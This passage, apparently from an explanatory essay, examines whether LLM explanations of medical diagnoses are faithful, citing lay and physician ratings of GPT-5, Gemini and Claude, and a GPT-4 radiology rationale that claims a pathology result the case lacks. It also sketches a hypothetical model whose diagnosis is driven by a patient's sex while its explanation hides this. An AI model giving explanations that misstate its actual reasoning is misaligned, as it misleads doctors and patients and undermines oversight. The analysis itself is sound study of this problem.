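The physicians saw clear differences between the models, especially in completeness. The lay people ranked the models in the same order for trustworthiness, but the models' average scores differed by only 0.15 points.

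Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether lay people put more trust in the answers that physicians considered accurate. They did for Gemini, with a correlation of 0.47, but the correlations for GPT-5 and Claude were close to zero, at 0.03 and 0.12. Lay trust correlated with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency at 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for Claude. Lay readers can apparently sometimes tell whether an argument is consistent, but this doesn't help much when a consistent argument starts from a wrong medical fact. Lay people also found GPT-5's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand.

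These correlations are rough. The average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5 in both groups, so even if the underlying judgments of physicians and lay people agreed perfectly, the correlation would be only about 0.5. By that standard, the figures for logical consistency look fairly strong. But the study calculated 45 correlations, and about two of them would look significant by chance.

The paper describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, logic and harm.

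Doctors can also become more likely to agree with a diagnosis after reading an explanation of it. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), a language model explained how a patient's complaints fitted a diagnosis that a doctor or another model had already made. Three experienced doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often after reading the explanations, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

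### Useful without being faithful

An explanation can persuade people for bad reasons and still give a careful reader something to check. In one of the radiology cases, a woman has a tumour behind her right eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. GPT-4's chain of thought correctly diagnoses melanoma that has spread from the eye. One step is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description doesn't include a pathology result. It mentions only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. A radiologist who compares that step with the case can see that the confirmation is missing, whether or not GPT-4 relied on it.

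A reader can check rule application in the same way as patient match. If the guessing model diagnoses depression after five days of symptoms and writes that the duration criterion is met, its explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor who checks that line will reject the diagnosis. Without the explanation, the doctor would have had only the word "depression" to judge. Savage and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's rationales for wrong answers and found that they often contained errors that a reader could find.

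The check works because the doctor compares the text with the record and the manual, which don't depend on the model. It fails if the doctor treats the text as evidence in its own right, as many lay people did with GPT-4V's descriptions of moles. A doctor who counts the symptoms before reading the model's list will probably notice an extra one more easily than a doctor who starts from the list.

Even the most careful reader can't detect a cause that leaves no mistake in the explanation. Suppose a woman and a man have notes that are identical apart from their sex. Both have five symptoms of depression and have missed one day of work. The model marks the impairment as significant only for the woman, because depression is more common among women in its training text, and so it diagnoses only her. The manual doesn't define how much impairment is significant, so each explanation is defensible.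 The woman's doctor will find every symptom in her record and a correct count, and has no reason to suspect that her sex determined the diagnosis. A hint in a referral letter could change the same judgement, and the explanation wouldn't reveal that either.

Only comparing the diagnoses for many such pairs would reveal this, and the explanations add almost nothing to that comparison. For example, image classifiers like those in the skin study can be less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, but a text about borders and colours would read the same whether or not the classifier had this fault. Xu, Hu and colleagues trained their classifiers to perform similarly across skin tones and checked the result by comparing accuracy on light and dark skin. The gap was 2.1 points for the classifier that judged moles and 5.6 points for the one that the physicians used.
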